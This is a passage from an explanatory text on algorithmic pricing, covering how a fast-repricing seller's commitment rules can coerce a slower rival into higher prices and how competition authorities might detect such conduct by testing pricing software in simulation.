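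| Fast seller's rule | Fast seller's price | Slow seller's price | Fast seller's profit | Slow seller's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No commitment | 4 | 4 | 32 | 32 |
| Always charge 1 less | 4.5 | 5.5 | 38.25 | 30.25 |
| Charge 5.8 if the rival charges 7.7, otherwise 0 | 5.8 | 7.7 | 47.0 | 18.5 |

The first rule raises both prices without a threat, since the fast seller profits from following it. The second contains a threat in the strict sense, because charging 0 would leave the fast seller with nothing. The slow seller complies because the most it could earn against a price of 0 is 18. Brown and MacKay (2025), in *Algorithmic Coercion with Faster Pricing*, analyze such outcomes as coercive equilibria, in which the fast firm earns as much as it can while keeping its rival willing to comply.

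The fast seller changes its price quickly but keeps its pricing rule fixed, so speed works differently here than in the Red King effect, where a slow learner gains because it holds its position. Firms can buy faster repricing. In a letter to the UK's competition authority, MacKay and Brown describe a service that charges $249 a month to reprice within 90 seconds of a competitor's change and $79 a month to reprice hourly. Condition (d) concerns this kind of difference in responsiveness, but the data on repricing intervals don't measure how much profit a firm gains by being faster than its rival.

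### What price records can show

Price records can show how quickly a seller reacts to its rivals and whether margins rise after it adopts new software. They show much less about threats, because a successful threat deters the price cut that would trigger it. When a seller does cut its price, a rival's matching cut may be retaliation, an ordinary best response, or a reaction to the same fall in costs.

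Calvano and colleagues suggest that competition authorities could demand a firm's pricing software and test it in a simulated copy of its market. Investigators could force price rises as well as cuts, and measure whether retaliating reduces the algorithm's profit. They would also need the rival's software, since algorithms in the simulations coordinated poorly with partners they had not trained with.
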